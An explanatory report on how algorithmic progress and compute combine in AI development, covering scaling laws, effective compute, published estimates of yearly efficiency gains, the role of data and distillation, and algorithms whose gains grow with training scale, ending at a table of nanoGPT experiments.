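# Algorithmic progress and compute: whether better algorithms replace hardware or multiply it, and whether a compute lead grows into an algorithmic lead

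## The two ingredients of AI progress and the questions about how they combine

The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are large networks of adjustable numbers (parameters), which developers tune on huge amounts of text until the network predicts that text well. Developers have two broad ways to make the next model better. They can use more computing power ("compute"), or they can find methods that get more out of each unit of compute. Researchers call the improvement in methods algorithmic progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, thinks the name may be misleading because much of the gain may come from better training data.

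Both ingredients have grown fast. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI reads the literature as showing that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance several-fold each year, with very wide error bars. We can't tell from these growth rates how one ingredient depends on the other. Better algorithms might make chips less important, or they might make each chip more useful. Finding better algorithms may also take a lot of chips, in which case the developers with the most chips may end up with the best algorithms too.

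### One stock of chips, several uses

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as a multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 1e24 FLOP, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. An Nvidia H800, a data-centre chip, can do at most about 1e15 operations a second, and real workloads reach only a fraction of that.

Training compute is the compute used in the final training run of one model. It is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas before the final run. Developers train small models with and without a proposed change, repeat the test at a larger size, and discard many of the ideas. Inference compute is used to run a finished model, usually for customers, though a developer can also use its models for its own research. EconoTimes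 reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) that Anthropic estimated AI-driven research took about 12% of its research and development (R&D) compute in one week of July 2026.

The same chips can do all of this because the arithmetic is nearly the same, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. A cluster that finishes a training run on Friday can be used on Monday to answer customers' questions or run a few hundred small experiments. Anthropic has built software that assigns its workloads across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

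There is some friction in moving compute between uses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips run at 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but at only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives a score. A developer may also lack control over the chips on which a cloud partner runs its models, and so be unable to move them to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) raises this point about both OpenAI and Anthropic.

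Still, to a first approximation, a developer has one budget to divide. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

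R&D compute in these figures includes both experiments and final training runs, with final runs making up the smaller part. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic data (text that models generate for other models to learn from) and other research. The quoted cost of training a model is therefore usually something like a tenth of the developer's spending on R&D compute.

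### Scaling laws, and what a better method does to them

Comparing the efficiency of two methods requires a measure of performance, and for language models the usual one is pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each token in a test text and averaging the results. A probability of one half contributes 0.69, one quarter contributes 1.39, and certainty contributes zero, so lower is better. Developers care about the loss because they can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring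 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

A scaling law describes how loss falls as training compute rises. In its simplest form:

L = L₀ + k · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to data. L₀ is a floor on the loss, which exists because text is partly unpredictable. If α = 0.15, for example, ten times the compute removes 29% of the gap between the loss and its floor, and halving the gap takes about a hundred times the compute. Developers think about compute in multiples because returns diminish steadily.

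A better method changes the curve. In the simplest case it slides the whole curve to the left, so that the new method reaches every level of loss with less compute than the old one needed, and by the same factor everywhere. That factor is the gain in algorithmic efficiency, A. The law becomes

L = L₀ + k · (A · C)^(−α)

and the product E = A × C is the effective compute: the amount that the old method would have needed to do equally well. The estimates in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) rest on a law of this family, with an added term for the passage of time.

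Suppose a developer trained a model last year with 4e24 FLOP, and a new method now matches it with 1e24. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, which laboratories also call a compute multiplier. The developer can take the gain as savings. Last year's run cost about $9 million and the new one costs about $2.2 million, using Denain and Wu's way of costing a run, with H800 chips working at a quarter of their peak speed and renting for $2 an hour. Or the developer can keep spending 4e24 FLOP and get a model that would have needed 1.6e25 with the old method. With α at 0.15, this stronger model closes 19% of the gap between the old model's loss and the floor. The developer can also split the gain, for example by spending 2e24 FLOP, half of last year's compute, on a model that would have needed 8e24 with the old method.

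Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain in 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it more carefully. A new method has a gain of f(C) if it needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old method does with compute C. The gain is a function of C because it may differ between small and large runs. If it does, the new method changes the slope of the curve as well as shifting it, and no single number A describes the method.

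Since A and C multiply, their growth rates add. If methods and training compute contribute equally to the growth of effective compute, and only methods speed up, then methods have to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra (2026) uses this reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and arrives at a factor of about 2.5 to 3.

The size of a gain also depends on how it is measured. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Loss alone would show almost no progress between them. Loss is even harder to compare between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's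 models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token without making them better.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, fits badly with the idea that algorithmic gains multiply compute for another reason. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability. But Epoch AI points out that if the largest run so far used 1e25 FLOP, distillation will not let anyone surpass that run's capabilities by using another 1e25 FLOP. Multiplying this saving into effective compute therefore overstates what distillation does at the frontier.

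### Three questions that people run together

**In use, does an algorithmic gain replace compute or raise its value?** The worked example allows both. A developer with a fixed goal, such as a customer-service model that is good enough, needs a quarter of the chips it needed before. A developer that wants the best model it can get now adds four units of effective compute with every unit it buys. That doesn't necessarily make chips more valuable, because returns diminish. With α again at 0.15, one more chip reduces the loss by about a fifth less than it would have before the gain. The answer therefore depends on how much a small further drop in loss is worth, and to whom.

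**In research, is compute an input to finding better algorithms, and can labour stand in for it?** Researchers, human or AI, have to think of ideas and write the code, and they need compute to run experiments. Cotra uses a deliberately simple model in which research labour and experiment compute matter about equally. In that model, ten times the labour on the same chips yields discoveries only about three times as fast, roughly the square root of ten. Whether that estimate is too low or too high depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The question becomes more pressing as AI models take over research work.

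**Does a compute lead grow into a lasting algorithmic lead?** This requires extra experiments to produce extra discoveries, and those discoveries to stay private long enough to matter. Denain and Wu mention that discoveries can spread through publications and rumours, through training on data that a leading model generates, and through working out from a model's behaviour how its developer built it. Sometimes a competitor only needs to learn that something is possible. If these routes are fast, competitors also benefit from the exploration that the leader funds.

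Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Algorithmic gains could make chips more useful but spread so quickly that nobody keeps a lead in methods. Experiments could be essential to research but small enough for a mid-sized developer to run.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows why these questions should be kept separate. It seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, using less training compute. But DeepSeek was matching a model that already existed, and when the goal is fixed, better algorithms always save chips. The result doesn't show that chips matter less than people had thought, because we don't know what the same methods would have achieved with ten times the hardware. The compute figure for the final training run also leaves out any earlier experiments. Epoch AI finds the quick catch-up less surprising if methods improve several-fold a year,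 especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. To the extent that it did, the episode is evidence about how fast advances spread between developers, and only weak evidence about how much compute it takes to make them.

### Why the answers matter

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability depend on effective compute, so misjudging algorithmic progress shifts the predicted date. Cotra's earlier forecasting model, bioanchors, had a median of around 2050 for artificial general intelligence. Epoch AI relays the criticism that this may have been more than a decade too late because the model underestimated algorithmic progress. Forecasts of sudden acceleration depend more on whether AI labour can substitute for experiments in AI research. If it can, models could improve their successors very quickly on existing chips, but otherwise the supply of chips would limit the pace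 of improvement.

Export controls restrict which developers can buy advanced chips, which directly reduces those developers' training compute. If finding better algorithms also takes compute, the controls slow their research too, and the damage accumulates over the years. Fast spillover counteracts this, because methods from abroad let the restricted developers do more with the chips they have.

Some proposals to slow AI development would cap or monitor training compute. Better methods weaken any fixed cap, because after a tenfold efficiency gain, a model that used to need 1e26 FLOP needs 1e25. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 1e26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong commenter backslashN (2026) took this as bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying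 compute. It may be, though someone fairly replied that "most" still allows for the strongest models to have used more.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, would base common limits on loss together with other measurements. Loss falls whether the improvement comes from chips or from methods, so a limit on it, unlike a compute cap, does not become outdated as methods improve. But Lorica relays Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to look for better training methods. With fewer large runs under way, they would also have more chips free for experiments.

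## How fast algorithmic efficiency has improved, and why it is hard to measure

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from how well a model performs and how much compute went into it, which they sometimes have to guess. The three main ways of doing this all show fast progress, but their estimates of the yearly improvement range from less than twofold to hundreds of times.

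### Retraining, curve fitting and benchmark scores

The most direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to fix a score and see how much compute successive methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 by re-implementing 15 popular open-source models. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. By 2019, reaching that accuracy took 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

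The estimated pace of algorithmic progress depends on the performance score chosen as the target. Epoch AI explains that an old method can reach an easy target with modestly more compute, so newer methods look only a little better. The old method might need vastly more compute to reach a hard target, which makes the gain look enormous. Estimates of the pace can differ about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one.

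Erdil and Besiroglu tried to avoid choosing a performance target in their 2022 paper for Epoch AI. They collected results for about a hundred vision models and fitted a statistical model, based on scaling laws, in which performance depends on compute, data and time. They estimated that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They attributed roughly 45% of the progress in image classification to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to larger datasets.

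*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the same approach to text, using more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections, WikiText and Penn Treebank. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, for a total gain of about 22,000-fold over the period. Even so, growth in compute contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

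The third way uses scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, instead of loss. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 of them into a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that each model has one capability number and each benchmark one difficulty number, and that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. Scores from models tested on the same two benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other, so even models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared. The dataset contains 1,324 scores from 179 models.

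They then relate capability to training compute:

Q = s · ln C + b

Q is capability, C is training compute, s is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the method. The estimate of s comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe but differ in training compute. The average value of s was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

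That figure is uncertain because it uses only four models from each LLaMA generation. The LLaMA 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain a year, and the LLaMA 3.1 models alone imply a twentyfold gain. With error bars, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold.

The estimate also depends on which models are compared. If Ho and colleagues follow the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the rate rises from sixfold to ninefold a year. They also looked for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute, and those estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, it would multiply efficiency by 5^12, or more than 200 million. A reply to the LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be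 60× per year* makes a related objection. Some developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute, and matching their models with less compute is different from improving on the most efficient methods available.

Epoch AI reviewed the language-model estimates in 2026, including higher ones by Scher and another by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The table adds the two vision studies and converts all the estimates to yearly factors. The ranges are not strictly comparable because their interval levels vary from 80% to 95%.

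| Estimate | Coverage | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Vision, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Vision | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
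| Scher | Mostly pretraining | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The review warns that its best guess might change from one day to the next. One simple comparison suggests a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Judging by how MMLU scores rise with compute among GPT models, that improvement implies a two- to fivefold efficiency gain per year. "Several-fold a year" seems a fair summary, but the data are not precise enough to justify basing a forecast on exactly threefold or exactly tenfold.

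### Separating new ideas from larger budgets

More data would not necessarily narrow these ranges, because compute and calendar time have risen together. The scaling law from the previous section shows the difficulty. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency A grows at a steady rate g. Taking logarithms gives

ln(L − L₀) = ln k − α · ln C − αg · t

where t is the year. A regression estimates one coefficient on compute, α, and one on time, αg. The rate of algorithmic progress is the coefficient on time divided by the coefficient on compute. If the estimate of α is wrong, the rate is wrong too.

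Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by 31% a year. If α is 0.15, methods must be improving threefold a year. But the same data also fit an α of 0.10 with methods improving tenfold, or an α of 0.20 with methods improving only 1.6-fold. If α is about 0.27, the growth in compute accounts for all of the improvement, and methods have not improved. If every model sat exactly on the trend, nobody could tell these cases apart. The only evidence for distinguishing them comes from models that used unusually much or little compute for their year.

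Those models are not a random sample. A developer tests its methods on small runs before deciding how much compute to buy, so the amount it buys depends partly on how good its methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out how this affects the estimates in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which assume that all developers have equally good methods in a given year.

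The bias can go either way. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the regression attributes the effects of both to scale, and algorithmic progress looks slower than it was. But a developer with better methods may choose not to pay for a huge training run because it can lead the market without one. If so, models with modest budgets do surprisingly well, scale looks almost useless, and the regression attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

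Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. When the true rate of progress was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data size and the quality of methods produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced an estimate of 93%. The exact numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

For evidence on the real direction, Whitfill compared the exponent from experiments that hold the method fixed and vary the amount of data, about 0.37, with the one from the observational study, about 0.04. The growth rate is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large. People describe this correction as cutting algorithmic progress about tenfold, but it applies to the exponential growth rate, not the yearly factor. A threefold yearly gain becomes about 1.13-fold, and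 the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 shrinks to about threefold.

A total gain of threefold over eleven years is hard to believe, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a 7.9-fold gain even in tiny models, just from replacing the LSTM, the standard network for text before 2017, with a modern transformer. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the original study attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in its dataset. A few months later, Whitfill's own paper with Snodin and Becker estimated a gain of threefold a year. The size of the correction is therefore doubtful, but the objection behind it still stands, and Epoch AI's reviewer, who worked on the original study, calls that objection potentially devastating.

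The LLaMA comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is meant to avoid this problem. Models within one generation share the same recipe, so the effect of better methods can't be mistaken for the effect of compute. When Ho and colleagues instead estimated s from all models with known compute, it rose from 0.168 to 0.22, and the yearly gain fell from sixfold to 2.7-fold. This is the expected result if some of the gains from better methods were attributed to scale. Whitfill's exponents point to the opposite error. A plain regression on compute and release date gave a twentyfold yearly gain on similar data.

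Developers can measure efficiency gains better using their own records. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses at how they calculate the rumoured gains of "10x a year". Suppose a company trains a model in 2025 with 1e25 FLOP and a better one in 2026 with 3e25. Using the scaling curve of its 2025 method, it estimates that the old method would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the new model. The gain is 1e26 divided by 3e25, or about threefold. The company doesn't have to separate the effects of time and compute, because it is comparing two known methods. But it does have to extend the old curve beyond its actual training runs, and outsiders rarely see these curves.

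### How much of the gain comes from better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's method should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. DeepSeek-V3 has a different design, including a mixture of experts (a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token), but Epoch AI finds it hard to see how such changes could add up to a millionfold gain. Part of the explanation may be that some methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues, and another part is probably data.

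Models learn more per token from higher-quality text, so a developer that filters its data well can reach the same score with less compute. In the statistics above, this looks the same as a better algorithm. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of the progress. Developers used to train on largely uncurated web pages, but now they filter and mix their sources and write or generate material for the tasks they want models to do well. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

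Distillation can greatly reduce the measured compute needed to train a model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with only 3% of its training compute. But the developer had to train BERT first, and the usual measure counts only the smaller model's final training run, so some of what looks like an algorithmic gain is compute spent elsewhere. The same happens when a large model generates synthetic text to train a smaller one.

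The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis and still found that efficiency improved sixfold a year. If distillation were driving the trend, one would expect the rate to rise when they put those models back, but it was about fivefold. However, developers seldom disclose what they trained on, so the main sample may still contain distilled models. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI's o3 may be one. Published estimates of the gain from data selection alone go up to about threefold in total, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* leaves them out of its totals because they are too uncertain.

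Epoch AI thinks data and scale both matter, and that neither obviously explains the whole gain. It favours data as the explanation for the most recent progress, because capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Methods that help only in larger training runs can't explain that improvement.

If much of the measured "algorithmic" gain comes from data, a rich developer can buy efficiency with little need for better ideas. A huge collection of expert-written problems costs money and generating synthetic data takes inference compute, whereas a change to a network is easy to copy once someone has published it.

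### Reinforcement learning and other gains that the measures miss

The estimates based on loss leave out everything that happens after pretraining. *Algorithmic progress in language models* explicitly excludes gains from better fine-tuning, prompting a model to reason step by step, and adding search. This omission is larger now than it was in 2023 because developers now put so much effort into reinforcement learning.

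Pretraining loss also fails to reflect gains in models other than GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a much worse score, 137 against 149, so ranking these two models by loss alone would have put them in the wrong order. Pretraining has also improved. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

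Benchmark scores do reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, but the compute behind it is hard to estimate because developers publish little about how much they use after pretraining. If an estimate of a model's training compute leaves out a large reinforcement learning run, the resulting improvement appears to have required no extra compute. Reasoning models also write long chains of thought before they answer, so part of their higher score comes from inference compute. Methods based on loss therefore understate the total gain, while methods based on benchmarks may overstate it.

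The few direct estimates for this stage are rough. Epoch AI lists gains that are usually 5- to 30-fold for individual techniques, and about tenfold for the first reasoning models on science and mathematics questions. Anthropic has given an informal estimate of threefold a year but has not explained how it got that figure.

Developers may also train their models for the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements with benchmarks that they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The frontier moves by about 0.55 units a year, so this kind of gaming can explain only a small part of the trend. The comparison is a weaker check on whether benchmark skill carries over to real work.

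Some engineering work doesn't show up in any of these measures. Keeping chips busy gets harder as they get faster and developers connect more of them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a company may need a stream of improvements just to hold its chip utilisation steady. To an outsider, the company will seem only to have bought more compute.

### Kaplan's disclosures and the place of compute

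Kaplan, who works at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Public estimates of training compute have typically been too high, and most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 1e26 FLOP. But he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

The training figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN relays, so it is more informative than it may look. Many of the models used considerably less than 1e26. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public information, had guessed 3e26 for the Opus 4 models but now thinks several of them used less than 1e26.

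Errors like this can bias outside estimates of progress. If analysts overstate every model's compute by the same factor, the estimated rate of improvement doesn't change, but if they overstate it more for recent models, those models look less efficient than they are and the estimated rate is too low.

Training compute can keep growing while staying under 1e26 FLOP. In early 2025, Willison (2025) relayed Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At the rates used in the previous section, $30 million buys about 1.4e25 FLOP, so a later model could use seven times as much and still stay below 1e26. The published threshold is consistent with the claim that algorithms dominated, but the evidence for that claim is Kaplan's knowledge of Anthropic's models.

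It also seems to contradict the finding that compute contributed more than algorithms up to 2023, but the two results cover different periods and measure different things, since the older study excluded reinforcement learning. The share due to algorithms also depends on how fast training compute grows. If algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows fourfold, algorithms supply 44% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. If algorithms improve tenfold and training compute only doubles, algorithms supply 77%. Algorithms can therefore come to dominate partly because final training runs are growing more slowly than before.

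Kaplan's remark about the importance of compute concerns a different use of chips from the 1e26 figure, which covers the training of a released model. Such final runs take only a small part of R&D compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. A company can therefore keep its final runs about the same size, multiply its spending on experiments, and release much better models. In a breakdown of effective compute, the improvement would count as algorithmic, even though it came largely from using more chips.

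## Algorithmic gains that grow with the size of the training run

More chips can show up as better algorithms because they allow more experiments, and also because some methods help more in large training runs than in small ones. If a developer adopts such a method and then keeps making its runs bigger, its training will look more efficient every year compared with the old method, even if its researchers discover nothing else.

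### The gain as a function of compute

Two scaling laws show when the compute-equivalent gain f(C) changes with compute. Call the gap between a model's loss and the floor its excess loss. Suppose it equals a · C^(−α) with the old method and b · C^(−α′) with the new one. The floor is the same for both. A developer that spent C on the old method can reach the same loss by spending C′ on the new one, where

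b · C′^(−α′) = a · C^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/α′) · C^(α/α′)

and dividing C by C′ gives the gain:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every size. If the new method has the larger exponent, its curve is steeper and the gain keeps growing with compute.

Small differences in the exponent matter a lot over a wide range of compute. With α = 0.05 and α′ = 0.06, the gain grows as the sixth root of compute, so a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by about 3.2. A method that halves the compute needed to match a 1e21 FLOP run would then match a 1e24 FLOP run with about 84% less compute.

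The formula also implies that a steeper method wastes compute in runs smaller than C = (b/a)^(1/(α′ − α)), where the curves cross. The crossing point may be too low to matter, but if it is higher, a method can look useless in a small test and still be valuable in a large run.

C in this formula is the old method's compute. If the gain is expressed in terms of the new method's compute, C′, it grows as C′^(α′/α − 1), and a thousandfold rise in C′ multiplies it by about four. Both conventions are reasonable, but mixing them up can change a long extrapolation several-fold.

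### Retraining the networks of the past decade

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT investigated which innovations produced the estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model and retrain the model to measure the effect. They used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

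Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the simple curve that each unit applies to its input) gave a gain of 1.17. Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent each token's position in the text, gave 1.44. Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it gave 1.87, and replacing the older SGD optimiser with Adam gave 1.67. Changing the schedule for the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) changed the result by less than 5%.

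These gains do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" by reverting four components at once to roughly their 2017 versions. Multiplying the separate estimates predicts that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as this model, but the measured figure was 1.33. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplication predicts 21.7 and the measured figure was 7.9. They compare putting one old part in a modern model to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts do not fit together. Testing one old part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each new part contributed. The size of the effect depends on the calculation, because the figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from fitted scaling curves, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9.

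The researchers then trained each kind of network at sizes from about 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind and fitted a power law to the excess loss. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Switching from LSTMs to transformers had raised the exponent by about a third, while years of refinements to the transformer had barely changed it.

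The gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer therefore widens with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77. Under the formula for f(C), the two exponents imply that each hundredfold rise in the LSTM's compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 3.6.

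The other scale-dependent change is in how developers split training compute (C) between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed with their Chinchilla models that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change rather than training models to measure it. They assumed the Chinchilla formula for loss was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule.

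Their formula gives almost no gain at 1e19 FLOP, because the two rules nearly agree there. The gain is 3.7 at 1.3e22 FLOP and about 18 at 1e24. It grows because the old rule gets further from the best split as runs get larger, not because a better network has a steeper curve. The calculation assumes that developers followed the old rule before 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

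Combining these results gives about a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM at a 2023 training budget of 1.3e22 FLOP. Switching from LSTMs to transformers under the old allocation rule contributes a factor of 352, and the new allocation rule contributes a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, mostly from mixture-of-experts models, for which the researchers took a twofold gain from the literature. Because the factors multiply, the researchers calculate shares using logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain, and the switch to transformers alone accounts for 72%.

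The published exponents give a total gain of about 3,360-fold only if C, here 1.3e22 FLOP, is the transformer's compute budget. If it were the LSTM's budget, the gain would be several hundredfold.

The reconstruction implies 2.1-fold progress a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the estimate it was meant to explain. The unexplained factor of 6.5 could come from better data, better tokenisers, many small improvements or an error in the exponents. In runs of only 1e16 FLOP, total algorithmic progress may have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years.

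The team's forum summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, describes an earlier version of this research that extrapolated to 2025 budgets and gave a larger total, above 20,000.

### Why the measured rate depends on the old method

Suppose a developer switched in 2017 from a method with an exponent of 0.05 to one with 0.06, and has since quadrupled its training compute every year without discovering anything new. The gain over the old method grows as the new method's compute to the power 0.2, so the developer's efficiency has risen by 32% a year relative to the old method but not at all relative to the new one.

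Gundlach and colleagues show the same thing with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use more compute each year. Compared with LSTMs, the gain grows by about 63% a year. Compared with ordinary "dense" transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the gain stays at a factor of two. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless we know which method it is relative to. Measured progress over LSTMs could continue for years without developers improving on the methods they already have.

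The estimates in the previous section mostly assume that better methods shift the curve without changing its slope. Ho and colleagues acknowledge making this assumption in their formula, Q = s · ln C + b, where better methods raise only b. If better methods raised s instead, the compute saved would depend on the level of capability. They left that case for future work.

Regressions with a single time trend have a similar problem. If a method from 2017 made the curve steeper, later models with larger budgets do better than the old curve predicts, and the difference is counted as the result of new ideas. Developers that compare each year's method with the previous year's avoid much of this confusion, because they update their baseline every year. But the gain they measure still applies only to runs of the size they tested.

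### Sorting advances into two kinds

Before the MIT experiments, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) proposed that major transitions such as the transformer depend on scale. The paper calls an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but little at low compute, where it may even do harm.

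From published results, they estimate gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token is compared with only some of the earlier ones. They classify all three as compute-dependent. Their compute-independent group includes rotary encoding and layer normalisation (a way of rescaling signals inside the network), each with a gain of about 1.7. It also includes FlashAttention, which arranges the calculation to suit the chip's memory. This made attention two to four times faster but didn't reduce the number of operations, so its gain in FLOP is 1.

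To test the classification, Sanderson and colleagues trained versions of nanoGPT, a small open-source implementation of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They compared how many steps the altered and unaltered models needed to reach the same loss, so a gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change to nanoGPT | Classification | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
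|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
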